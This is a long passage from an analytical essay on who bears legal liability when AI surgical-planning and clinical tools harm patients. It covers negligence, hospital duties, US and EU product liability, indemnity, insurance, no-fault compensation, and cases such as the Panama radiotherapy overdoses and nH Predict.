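Their remedy is to make meaningful participation by a doctor part of the standard of care, which they admit would be expensive. It could also harm patients if doctors had to approve every case, since reviewers sometimes spoil good plans more often than they correct bad ones. They also suggest that medicine may need a group of researchers to audit the machines, which would address the loss of expertise more directly.

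Berz argues that a duty to use AI requires more than superior accuracy, because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and may produce worse results for a minority of patients. In her view, the duty requires regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as NICE, and enough information about the system's data and limits for a clinician to judge when to use it. If these conditions were met, a clinician who declined to use the system would have to give a better reason than unease. A duty to follow a particular recommendation would also require that the clinician can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it.

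Her case for endorsement is convincing, because individual surgeons cannot evaluate a neural network. The requirement for an explanation is more doubtful, because doctors can have a duty to prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that it works. For a hip plan, showing the surgeon the landmarks on the scan would be a better safeguard than an explanation, which can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

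### Moving responsibility towards designers and approvers

Berz's framework shifts part of the burden of justification from clinicians to those who design, approve and endorse AI systems. The developer would have to disclose what data it used and where the system performs badly, and a body such as NICE would decide whether using the system is good practice. If they had not done this, a court could not fault a surgeon for declining to follow the software. The surgeon would still have to justify the decision for the particular patient, so the framework shifts less responsibility to developers than a rule making them pay for every wrong plan would.

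She also wants missing records to count against whoever should have kept them. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing call log did not have the same effect, because the defendant had no duty to keep it. If a hospital deleted the AI's plan for a hip that later dislocated, a court might view the patient's evidence more favourably, as in *Keefe*, especially if a law required the hospital to keep logs. But a wrong output does not prove negligence by itself, since even well-tested systems make some errors.

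A proposal published in Nature in July 2026 would assign responsibility according to how large a role AI played in the decision. This seems fair when the hospital has decided in advance that software will finalise the plan, because the surgeon then has little control over it. But a surgeon could also enlarge the AI's role, and so reduce their own responsibility, by not checking its work. To prevent this, courts would have to consider the role the surgeon was supposed to play as well as the one they played.

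Berz thinks legislators might consider compensating patients without proof of fault, or dividing liability in proportion to each party's contribution, when nobody can work out who was responsible for an injury. She thinks these changes would probably need legislation.

### The hospital's own negligence

Under vicarious liability, a hospital is normally liable for the negligence of staff it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If an employed surgeon carelessly approves a bad plan, the patient can claim against the hospital. Many surgeons in the United States are not hospital employees, so their patients may not be able to claim this way. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that American law holds physicians responsible whether or not they used AI, though liability can extend to hospitals.

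NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, also have a non-delegable duty, meaning they remain responsible for a patient's care even when someone else provides part of it. Clyde & Co conclude that this duty will apply to trusts that use AI. A trust could not escape a claim by arguing that an outside company's software had planned the operation.

A hospital can itself be negligent, for example by buying a planner without checking it on local patients or by leaving surgeons no time to review its output. This matters most to a patient whose surgeon had only two minutes for the review but did as well as anyone could in that time, and so was not at fault. She would still have to prove that a longer review would probably have caught the error. Suppose surgeons catch 50% of wrong plans in two minutes and 80% in ten, including all those they would have caught in two. The longer review would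 then catch 30 of every 50 errors that the short one misses, or 60%, and her claim could succeed. If ten minutes raised the catch rate only to 70%, the longer review would catch 40% of the missed errors, and the same argument would fail.

Nobody yet knows exactly what courts will expect of hospitals. An article on Mondaq says judges take professional guidance into account, so professional bodies could help define what a "reasonable NHS Trust" should do about AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to record which version of an AI tool was in use and why clinicians followed or overrode it. It also tells clinicians always to check AI results before making a decision. A patient's lawyer could quote that advice against a trust that gave clinicians no time to check.

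### Few claims reach a judgment

Courts have rarely ruled on these questions. Neel Guha and Michelle Mello reviewed 803 court cases for Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries linked to AI or other software, some of them unrelated to health care. The Texas lawsuits over TruDi have not yet produced a ruling on fault. In England, NHS Resolution says in its guidance that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools. It describes AI as still relatively new to negligence claims and asks NHS organisations to report potential claims early.

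Even when patients bring claims, courts may not get the chance to clarify the law. NHS Resolution reports that 99.8% of clinical negligence cases in England did not go to trial in 2024–25. Patients and hospitals therefore have to negotiate settlements by guessing what a court would decide, and the experiments with mock jurors are some of the only evidence they have for now. Members of the UK's National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI in health care.

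## Developer liability, contracts and insurance

A patient whose surgeon and hospital took reasonable care may still have a claim against the developer of the planning software. Product liability depends mainly on whether the product was defective, so she may not need to show that anyone was careless. In the United States, several obstacles could stop her from winning. A new European law removes some of them, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

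### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one metal hip stem. A *design defect* makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, and in most states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. *Failure to warn* means the maker gave inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk.

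A wrong hip plan is rarely a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the program is the same. If the software misplaces a landmark, it would usually do so in any hospital that gave it the same scan. A corrupted installation would be an exception. A lawyer could argue that the developer intended all its plans to be right, so every wrong plan departs from the design. That argument would make the developer liable for every error, however rare, and courts would probably reject it.

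A design claim is more promising. Suppose the software often misplaces landmarks on worn hip sockets because the developer trained it on few scans of such sockets. The patient could argue that the developer should have used more of these scans, or shown surgeons when the program was unsure. Law360's *AI in the Operating Room* (2024), an article for device makers, advises them to add confidence ratings to their products' recommendations. A patient could cite that advice as evidence that a design with such ratings was a reasonable alternative.

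The alternative design also has to be safer overall. Suppose a planner gets 20 of 1,000 hips wrong. A version that withholds its 300 lowest-confidence plans avoids 8 of those errors, but surgeons then plan those 300 hips by hand and get 12 wrong. The total rises to 24, so the original is not defective merely because it lacks this feature.

A failure-to-warn claim fits best when the developer knew about a weakness and left it out of the instructions. Law360 gives the example of a doctor who did not know that a device would not work in certain situations. If the instructions warned against planning surgery on hips with old implants and the surgeon ignored the warning, the patient's better claim is against the surgeon.

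### Whether software is a product

These categories help the patient only if the software is legally a product, and American courts have not settled whether it is. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. A hip plan is much more like a chart than an encyclopedia, which supports treating the software that produces it as a product.

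In reply, a developer could cite *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), in which another federal appeals court held that a tool that scored defendants' risk for New Jersey judges was not a product under state law. Like the risk score, a hip plan is a recommendation to a professional. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, a patient could find it easier to sue over a hip planner's faulty measurement than over a chatbot's bad advice to have surgery.

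Mondaq reports that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act would still cover AI built into a physical product, so the same planning program might be covered inside a bone-milling robot but not when a hospital downloads it separately, although the risk to the patient is the same. The Law Commission plans to review the law.

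### Warning the surgeon and warning the hospital

Under the learned intermediary rule, which most US states follow, the maker of a medical device generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. The reasoning is that the doctor understands the risks and can judge how they apply to the particular patient. A developer that told surgeons its planner performs poorly on worn sockets has usually met its duty to warn, even if the surgeons didn't tell their patients. If the developer did not tell surgeons, the patient still has to show that a warning would have changed what her surgeon did, which is difficult if the surgeon never read the manual.

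*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) extended the duty to warn in Washington state. In 2008, a surgeon used the da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Taylor was obese and had had abdominal surgery, and Intuitive had advised surgeons to avoid such patients in their early cases. He suffered serious complications and died about four years later.

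A jury found for Intuitive after considering only its warnings to the surgeon. The Supreme Court of Washington ordered a new trial because Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought its robot. The hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and how much training they need, and it cannot do this well without knowing the dangers.

That reasoning suits AI planning because hospitals control much of the review. A developer might know from its own tests that surgeons miss most landmark errors when they have two minutes to review a plan but catch most of them when they have ten. Telling the surgeons would do little good if the hospital set the schedule. However, *Taylor* interprets one state's product liability statute, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

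### Federal approval as a defence

Federal law stops states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the FDA's or add to them, and a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this blocks most claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one, because the FDA had not set specific safety requirements for it.

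Most planning software reaches the market through that easier route, so federal law usually does not bar claims against its developers. But Medical Economics cites *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a federal court in Louisiana accepted FDA authorisation as a defence for a glucose monitor that had entered the market through a de novo request.

If other courts follow *Dickson*, patients could have the weakest claims against the developers of the most autonomous systems. If software finalised hip plans by itself, patients would lose the surgeon's check and might also lose the right to sue the developer. The argument for protecting the developer is that the FDA would have examined such a product more closely, but that review would not compensate a patient who needed a second operation.

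### Proving a defect in an opaque model

Even without these legal barriers, the patient needs evidence. Law360 notes that a plaintiff usually has to describe the design defect in detail and show that an alternative design would have avoided the danger. The developer holds the training data and test results, and the patient may be unable to get them before suing. In the TruDi case, Erin Ralph failed to get answers from Acclarent before she sued.

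An expert can use a saved hip plan to show that the program placed a landmark off the bone. That error alone does not prove that the design was defective, because even a well-designed program sometimes makes errors. If another company's planner finds the right landmark on the same scan, the patient has some evidence that a safer design was possible. An update that fixes the fault after her operation is less useful to her, because federal courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of a defect.

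Most patients cannot afford such experts themselves, so their lawyers will take a case only if the expected fee justifies the cost. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists the severity of the harm, the ease of proving the claim and the patient's appeal to lawyers as a client among the factors that affect the chance of redress. Suppose a repeat hip operation is worth $150,000 in damages, the patient has a 30% chance of winning, and the lawyer takes a third. The expected fee is $15,000. If the experts cost $60,000, no sensible lawyer would take the case. A stroke worth $3 million would bring an expected fee of $300,000 on the same terms.

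### The Alabama heart-screening case

A developer can also use its contracts to argue that it did not take responsibility for the medical decision. In 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (SC-2022-0847), a wrongful death case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

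A contract between a developer and a clinic does not ordinarily take away the rights of a patient who never signed it. It can be evidence that the developer did not undertake to provide medical care, and almost any developer of planning software could include a term to that effect. The contract should help the developer less against a claim that the software itself was defective. A car maker could not escape liability for bad brakes by having the dealer agree that drivers are responsible for stopping.

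Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama result shows that a medical developer may still be able to leave that responsibility with a doctor. A contract that does this is fair to a surgeon who had the time and information to check the plan, but not to one who had neither.

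### The European Union's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses several of these obstacles. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and according to the preamble this covers AI systems, whether they run on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices count as manufacturers and are liable as such. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

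A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient does not have to prove that an alternative design existed. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. A product is not defective solely because a better product or a later update exists.

Developers remain responsible after the sale for what they still control. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a developer learned in March that its planner misread images from a new type of scanner and had not fixed this by October, it could not escape liability by showing that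 the planner was sound when the hospital bought it.

Updates can also bring older products under the new rules. Software already on the market by 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. But if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, then under the preamble to the new rules it counts as newly placed on the market at that point. Retraining the network that outlines the bones might be a substantial modification, but a cosmetic change such as a new screen font would not be.

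Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A plan with a misplaced landmark and a scan of the badly tilted cup would probably be enough. She could then ask for the developer's test results on similar hips.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but Article 10 lets her rely on presumptions, which the developer can rebut. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

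- The developer fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

An obvious malfunction would include a plan that puts the cup outside the pelvis, but not a landmark that is a few millimetres out. The rule about safety requirements already covers breaches of the existing device rules, but it will not cover breaches of the AI Act's duties for medical devices until those duties start in August 2028.

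For subtler errors, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, a court must presume what the patient cannot prove, provided she shows that it is likely. One example of such difficulty in the preamble is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This is a major change for a patient injured by an opaque model, but it doesn't help her much if well-placed hip implants dislocate almost as often as badly placed ones, because the causal link may not be likely.

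The Directive also prevents the result of the Alabama case. Under Article 15, a contract cannot exclude or limit the developer's liability to an injured person. Under Article 13, a surgeon's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer may recover part of it from the surgeon or hospital. The developer has one defence that could matter for AI, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence should rarely work for a planner that fails on worn sockets, because testing it on worn sockets would have revealed the problem.

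Patients who want to sue a hospital for careless use of AI get no such help. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. National negligence law still governs these claims, so a European patient may now find it easier to sue the developer than a hospital that gave her surgeon only two minutes to check the AI's plan.

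### What American doctors, hospitals and device makers want

In the United States, the AMA has called for clearer accountability. Its issue brief of 29 October 2026 gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026) reports the association's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control how others build and deploy the system. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the brief also warns that patients injured by a defective system or its careless introduction may be unable to recover damages.

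Two weeks earlier, the AMA had published a framework for AI agents. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. For a hip plan, this would mean asking what the developer knew about worn sockets, how long the hospital allowed for review, and whether the surgeon could have seen the error. These are the right questions, but they do not determine what share of the damages each party should pay.

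The policy the AMA's delegates adopted on 9 November is more favourable to doctors. The association wants federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data, and wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible if they require the use of a product that causes harm. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation.

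Together, these protections could free a surgeon from liability whether or not they followed the plan. Protection for following it depends largely on the words "as intended". The FDA cleared AIJOINT to assist surgeons, so a surgeon who approves its plans without reviewing them is arguably not using it as intended and would not be protected. Legislators could write a review requirement into the law. Protection for rejecting AI advice should also have a limit, because a surgeon can reject a correct plan for a bad reason.

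The order of reforms poses a more serious risk. If a state shields physicians first, while developers can still argue that software is not a product or that federal law blocks the claim, some patients might have nobody to sue. The AMA's proposal would work better if it shielded physicians only when the patient could recover damages from an insured developer or hospital.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because hospitals can find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed's position is about regulation, but it also affects liability, because patients will lack the evidence they need to prove a defect if neither hospitals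 nor developers count the failures.

Congress has not decided between these positions. The draft PATIENT AI Act would only convene a public meeting on how to divide liability. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes a broader draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against AI developers. Patients would not have to prove an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", and contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable. Companies that deployed AI would face the same liability as developers if they substantially modified a product or intentionally misused it.

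### How indemnity clauses move the cost

After a court decides who owes the patient money, a contract may determine who bears the loss. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses from claims. Suppose a patient wins $400,000 against a hospital and a developer, and the court finds the developer 60% responsible. Suppose also that state law lets her collect the full sum from either one, and she collects it from the hospital.

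| Contract between hospital and developer | Developer finally pays | Hospital finally pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| No relevant clause | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| Developer indemnifies hospital in full | $400,000 | $0 |
| Developer's total liability to hospital capped at $50,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies developer in full | $0 | $400,000 |

The patient receives $400,000 in every case, but the indemnification clause changes who has a reason to prevent the next injury. A developer whose customers cover all its losses saves nothing in damages by fixing the software. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's October framework targets these clauses in vendors' contracts.

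Lawyers give hospitals and developers opposite advice. Law360 suggests that device makers include terms excluding liability for errors in data processing. NSO calls AI a buyer's market and tells organisations to bargain for an indemnity, adequate insurance for the developer, help with monitoring, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use will not apply. In *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, ArentFox Schiff expects AI vendors to resist broad indemnities, especially where they use data to improve models for other clients. It also recommends that contracts name claims about algorithmic bias.

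A hospital's bargaining power depends on the seller. A small company selling one hip-planning tool may agree to indemnify the hospital to win its first large customer, but the biggest AI companies have less need to. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents and control them. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes him as saying that for now "it's the health system". A hospital that cannot get an indemnity can still refuse to buy the product, or limit its use to cases that a clinician has time to check.

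### What insurance can and cannot cover

An indemnity is worthless if the developer can't pay it, so the developer's insurance matters as much as its promise. Doctors and hospitals usually have malpractice insurance, which covers professional negligence, while product makers buy product liability insurance. AI that acts alone may not fit either type. Tanner reports that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability. Utah is also considering shared liability. Malpractice cover is consistent with Doctronic's argument that its AI practises medicine, but if a court decided that the AI was a defective device, the insurer might dispute the claim.

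A hospital should also check its own insurance policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. General liability cover is separate from malpractice insurance, but a hospital could wrongly assume that one of its policies must apply.

Insurance works best when losses are independent, but one software fault can injure many patients at once. Suppose a bad update leads to 300 repeat operations, each worth $100,000 in damages, for a total of $30 million. If the developer's policy pays at most $5 million a year and the company has no other assets, each patient gets less than $17,000. A law that requires "adequate" insurance should therefore base the minimum on both how much one patient might claim and how many patients could be treated before someone noticed a fault.

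Insurers can also encourage safety by charging careful developers less. If a planner causes 20 valid claims of $100,000 for every 10,000 hip operations it plans, the insurer has to collect at least $200 per plan to cover them. Halving the number of claims would save $100 per plan, which could pay for a lot of testing. But insurers need to know how many plans each version has made and how many went wrong, and few hospitals publish either figure.

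### Shared liability, strict liability and no-fault compensation

Under shared liability, a court divides the damages among the surgeon, hospital and developer according to their fault. Strict liability makes the developer pay for injuries from a defective product, even if the developer was careful. A no-fault scheme pays patients from a fund without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or that a product was defective.

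Suppose a planning error will injure ten patients, costing each $50,000, and the developer can prevent it for $300,000. The fix is worthwhile because it avoids $500,000 in harm. Suppose also that three of the patients could prove fault and seven could prove a defect. Under shared liability, the developer would bear half the damages.

| | Shared liability | Strict liability | No-fault fund with a flat levy |
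|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients paid | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total paid to patients | $150,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer's saving if it fixes the fault | $75,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
| Cheaper for the developer to fix it? | No | Yes | No |

Shared liability makes each party pay for its own part in the harm, which seems fair, but it also weakens the developer's incentive to fix defects. A developer that would bear only half the damages from the few successful claims may ignore a worthwhile fix. Shared liability does give surgeons and hospitals a reason to review plans carefully, which strict developer liability alone would not. Making the developer strictly liable for defects, while letting it recover a contribution from a negligent surgeon or hospital, can preserve both incentives.

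*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,452 closed US claims and found that each dollar of compensation came with another 54 cents in administrative costs, including lawyers, experts and courts. Shared liability could cost more, because three defendants may each hire experts to blame the other two. Strict liability would remove the need to argue about whether the developer took enough care, but the parties could still dispute whether the product was defective. Developers would pass some of the cost on in higher prices, and might stop offering plans for rare deformities where errors are more likely.

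New Zealand has had a no-fault accident scheme since 1974, and patients whose injuries it covers generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme covers injuries caused by treatment, including equipment failure, but not those that are a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment. Sweden requires healthcare providers to carry patient insurance, which pays for certain injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided and for some caused by faulty medical devices. A patient in either country might receive compensation for a badly planned hip operation without having to prove whether the surgeon or the developer was at fault.

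The cost of no-fault compensation depends on which injuries count. If 200 of 10,000 hips dislocate and the software causes ten of those dislocations, paying $50,000 for each of the ten costs $500,000, while paying for all 200 costs $10 million. The cheaper scheme has to identify the ten, which brings back much of the argument about causation, though an expert panel could settle it more cheaply than a court. Patients may also receive less than they would from a successful lawsuit.

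For hip planning, where many injuries are too small to justify a lawsuit, a fund that pays for avoidable injuries would probably reach more patients than either form of liability. It would need a different levy from the flat one in the example. If developers paid more per plan as more payments were traced to their product, they would again save money by fixing faults. Hospitals would have to record which version of the software was used to plan each operation so that the fund could trace payments to the right product.

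## Decisions made far from their consequences

A surgeon who approves a hip plan usually operates on the patient soon afterwards and sees her again within weeks. Other people who affect the result never meet her. An engineer decided how much landmark error to tolerate, a manager decided how much time to allow for reviewing plans, and an insurer's employee may decide how long she can stay in a nursing facility. Such people can be distant from the patient in four ways, and each makes a different rule harder to apply.

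| Distance | Example for one hip replacement | Rule under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The cup works loose 15 years after the surgeon approved the plan | Time limits on claims |
| Place | The developer is in another country | Jurisdiction, which settles what court can hear the claim |
| Organisation | An insurer refuses to pay for rehabilitation | Duty of care and licensing, which usually apply to the clinicians who treat the patient |
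| Number of people | An engineer, a buyer, a manager and a surgeon each made part of the decision | Causation and accountability |

An accident in Panama involved all four, with planning software far simpler than today's.

### The radiotherapy accident in Panama

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated cancers with a beam of radiation from a cobalt unit. Staff put shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a planning program calculated how long the beam should stay on. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) says that the program accepted at most four blocks per beam, but one oncologist wanted five. In August 2000, the hospital's physicists found they could get round the limit by tracing several blocks as if they were one.

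They traced the inner edges of the blocks in one loop and the outer edges in another. If the loops ran in opposite directions, the program gave essentially the right treatment time. If they ran in the same direction, it calculated that only about half as much radiation would reach a point 10 centimetres deep, so it roughly doubled the time. Either way, the screen showed the blocks in the correct positions and gave no warning. The manual did not explain how to trace a block, and one passage said it made no difference whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise.

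Twenty-eight patients with pelvic cancers had received too much radiation before the physicists found the error in March 2001. Two physicists had signed the charts after checking only that the program's figures had been copied correctly. Nobody recalculated a treatment time by hand or measured the dose in a tank of water. External auditors visited in February 2001, while the overdoses were still happening. They tested the program with one block and found an error of about 2% at most. The physicists had not written down their new method, so the auditors did not know to test it.

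The treatment times were about twice those of similar patients, which an attentive colleague might have spotted. But the hospital was treating 70 to 80 people a day on one machine, often with only a technologist present in the evening. Patients had their radiotherapy at one site and their follow-up at another, usually with a different oncologist. In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually long-lasting diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they assumed the program's calculations were correct.

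Eight of the 28 patients had died by the time the IAEA's team arrived in May 2001, at least five of them probably from radiation. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) reports that 23 had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation. Borrás had investigated the accident for the Pan American Health Organization.

The people closest to the software received the heaviest punishments. AuntMinnie's *Panama health ministry sanctions 12 employees* reports that the ministry dismissed two physicists and barred them from the profession for life. It also dismissed one oncologist and suspended four others for one to six months. Patients and doctors complained that the sanctions targeted individuals when faulty procedures were more to blame, according to AuntMinnie's *Panama to review employee sanctions following nuclear accident* (2001).

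Prosecutors then charged three physicists, but neither the hospital nor any oncologist. In November 2004, a court acquitted one physicist and sentenced each of the others to four years in prison. La Estrella de Panamá's *The low cost of lives* reports that a judge later replaced the prison terms with fines of $7,300 each. It also reports a larger fine for the third physicist, which conflicts with the acquittal unless a higher court reversed it.

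The program's maker, Multidata, had described it in the manual as a "decision support system" and told users to verify every result independently. Following that advice would have prevented the accident. But Borrás reports that the FDA found the company had received at least six complaints about calculation errors with certain blocks and had not identified the cause. A general instruction to check everything should not excuse a maker for failing to disclose a particular fault it knows about. The rule on warnings to doctors supports this, since a surgeon can only guard against dangers that the maker has disclosed.

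In 2003, a US court order restricted Multidata's business. The company kept making and distributing devices, according to the FDA (Fierce Biotech, *FDA urges docs not to use Multidata's radiation devices*). The FDA ordered the company to stop in March 2016, and it then closed permanently, according to MDedge.

### A claim that no court would hear

The Panamanian patients sued Multidata in Missouri, where it was based. *Panamanian Conflict Rules Trump Forum Non Conveniens* (Cuniberti, 2010) describes how the case then went back and forth. In January 2004, the Missouri court dismissed it under a doctrine that lets a judge decline a case if a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it. This was reasonable, since the hospital and the witnesses were in Panama.

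The patients sued again in Panama, where a court dismissed the case in 2006 because they had already sued abroad. The defendant companies appealed because they wanted the case to stay in Panama. In August 2010, Panama's Supreme Court ruled against the companies under a law that bars Panamanian judges from hearing a case a foreign court has declined in this way. More than nine years after the accident, neither country's courts had decided in this litigation whether the software was defective.

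A hospital that buys software for planning hip surgery from abroad could leave its patients in the same position as Panama's. The EU's new Product Liability Directive reduces this risk by letting patients claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU when the maker is based elsewhere. Panama's patients needed a company like that, with enough insurance, more than a clearer definition of a defect.

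### A doctor who only answers the telephone

In August 2014, Susan Warren, 54, went to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, with abdominal pain and a fever. A nurse practitioner wanted to admit her to a hospital that belonged to another organisation. The hospital assigned the call at random to a doctor named Dinter, who had never met Warren. After a brief conversation, he allegedly refused to admit her, and she died three days later from an untreated infection, according to Policy & Medicine's *Minnesota Supreme Court Expands Medical Malpractice Liability Outside of Physician-Patient Relationship*.

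Her son sued. Two lower courts held that Dinter owed her no duty because she was not his patient. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed them and sent the case back. The majority held that a doctor can owe a duty to someone he has never treated if he could foresee that she would rely on his advice and be harmed if it was careless. Dinter also controlled access to the hospital, so his answer did more than inform the nurse's decision.

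The ruling did not establish that Dinter was careless or that he caused the death. The Minnesota Supreme Court's summary of the evidence includes the defence expert's opinion that Warren would probably have died even with immediate admission. Two justices dissented, and the majority acknowledged that many states do require a doctor–patient relationship, as the legal reporter Jones noted.

Critics fear that the rule will discourage doctors from helping colleagues, and Miller (2020), in *Torts*, argues that such a broad test could end informal consultations. That would harm patients too, especially in places with few specialists. But a duty to take reasonable care does not require a doctor on the telephone to know what a full examination would have shown. A court can judge the doctor's answer by what the caller described and what the doctor should have asked. It can also distinguish a colleague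 who offers an opinion from a doctor whose refusal keeps the patient out of the hospital.

Remote review of AI plans raises the same question. Suppose a specialist in a city checks AI-generated plans for hip surgery at three rural hospitals. She can foresee that the local surgeons will rely on her approval, so under *Warren* she would probably owe their patients a duty of care. She might not owe one in a state that requires a doctor–patient relationship. Hospitals could avoid this uncertainty by stating in the contract that she owes this duty.

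If a hospital instead had a language model answer the nurse's call, no doctor on the call would owe the patient a duty of care. The patient's family would have to show that the model was a defective product, or that the hospital was careless to let it decide admissions. The second claim fits the reasoning in *Warren* well, because the hospital would know that callers would act on the model's answer.

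### When an insurer refuses to pay

An insurer can change a patient's treatment without giving medical advice. After a hip operation, a frail patient may need several weeks in a nursing facility. If the insurer stops paying on day 14, she can pay for the remaining stay herself, appeal or go home. Whether the refusal counts as a medical decision affects who may make it and who is responsible for it.

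An early case concerned Lois Wickline, a patient covered by California's public insurance programme. After she had an operation on her arteries in 1977, her surgeon asked the programme for eight more days in hospital. One of the programme's doctors approved four without examining her. She went home, her condition worsened, and surgeons had to amputate her leg. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), an appeal court held that the programme was not liable, because her own doctors had discharged her and had not protested against the shorter stay. But the court said that an insurer could be liable if a badly designed cost-control system led to a harmful refusal of care.

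*Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997) was about a doctor's licence, not compensation. John Murphy, the medical director of an Arizona insurer, refused to approve a gallbladder operation that the patient's surgeon had recommended. The surgeon operated anyway and complained to the state medical board. Murphy argued that he had made an insurance decision and was not practising medicine. The Arizona Court of Appeals ruled that he had made a medical decision, so the board could review his conduct.

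Under *Wickline*, the treating doctor is responsible for objecting to a refusal, even though the insurer controls the money. *Murphy* instead allows a medical board to question the insurer's doctor directly. This is fairer to the treating doctor, but it works only if a doctor made the refusal, because software has no licence for the board to review.

The most prominent current case about such software concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Families of patients in private Medicare plans, which cover mainly older Americans, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

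The judge has ruled that federal Medicare law blocks several of the families' claims. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the surviving claims are based on their insurance contracts. UnitedHealth wrote in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the families can argue that it broke this promise. This makes the case narrower than it sounds, because if a physician copied the program's prediction into every refusal, UnitedHealth might have kept its promise however inaccurate the predictions were.

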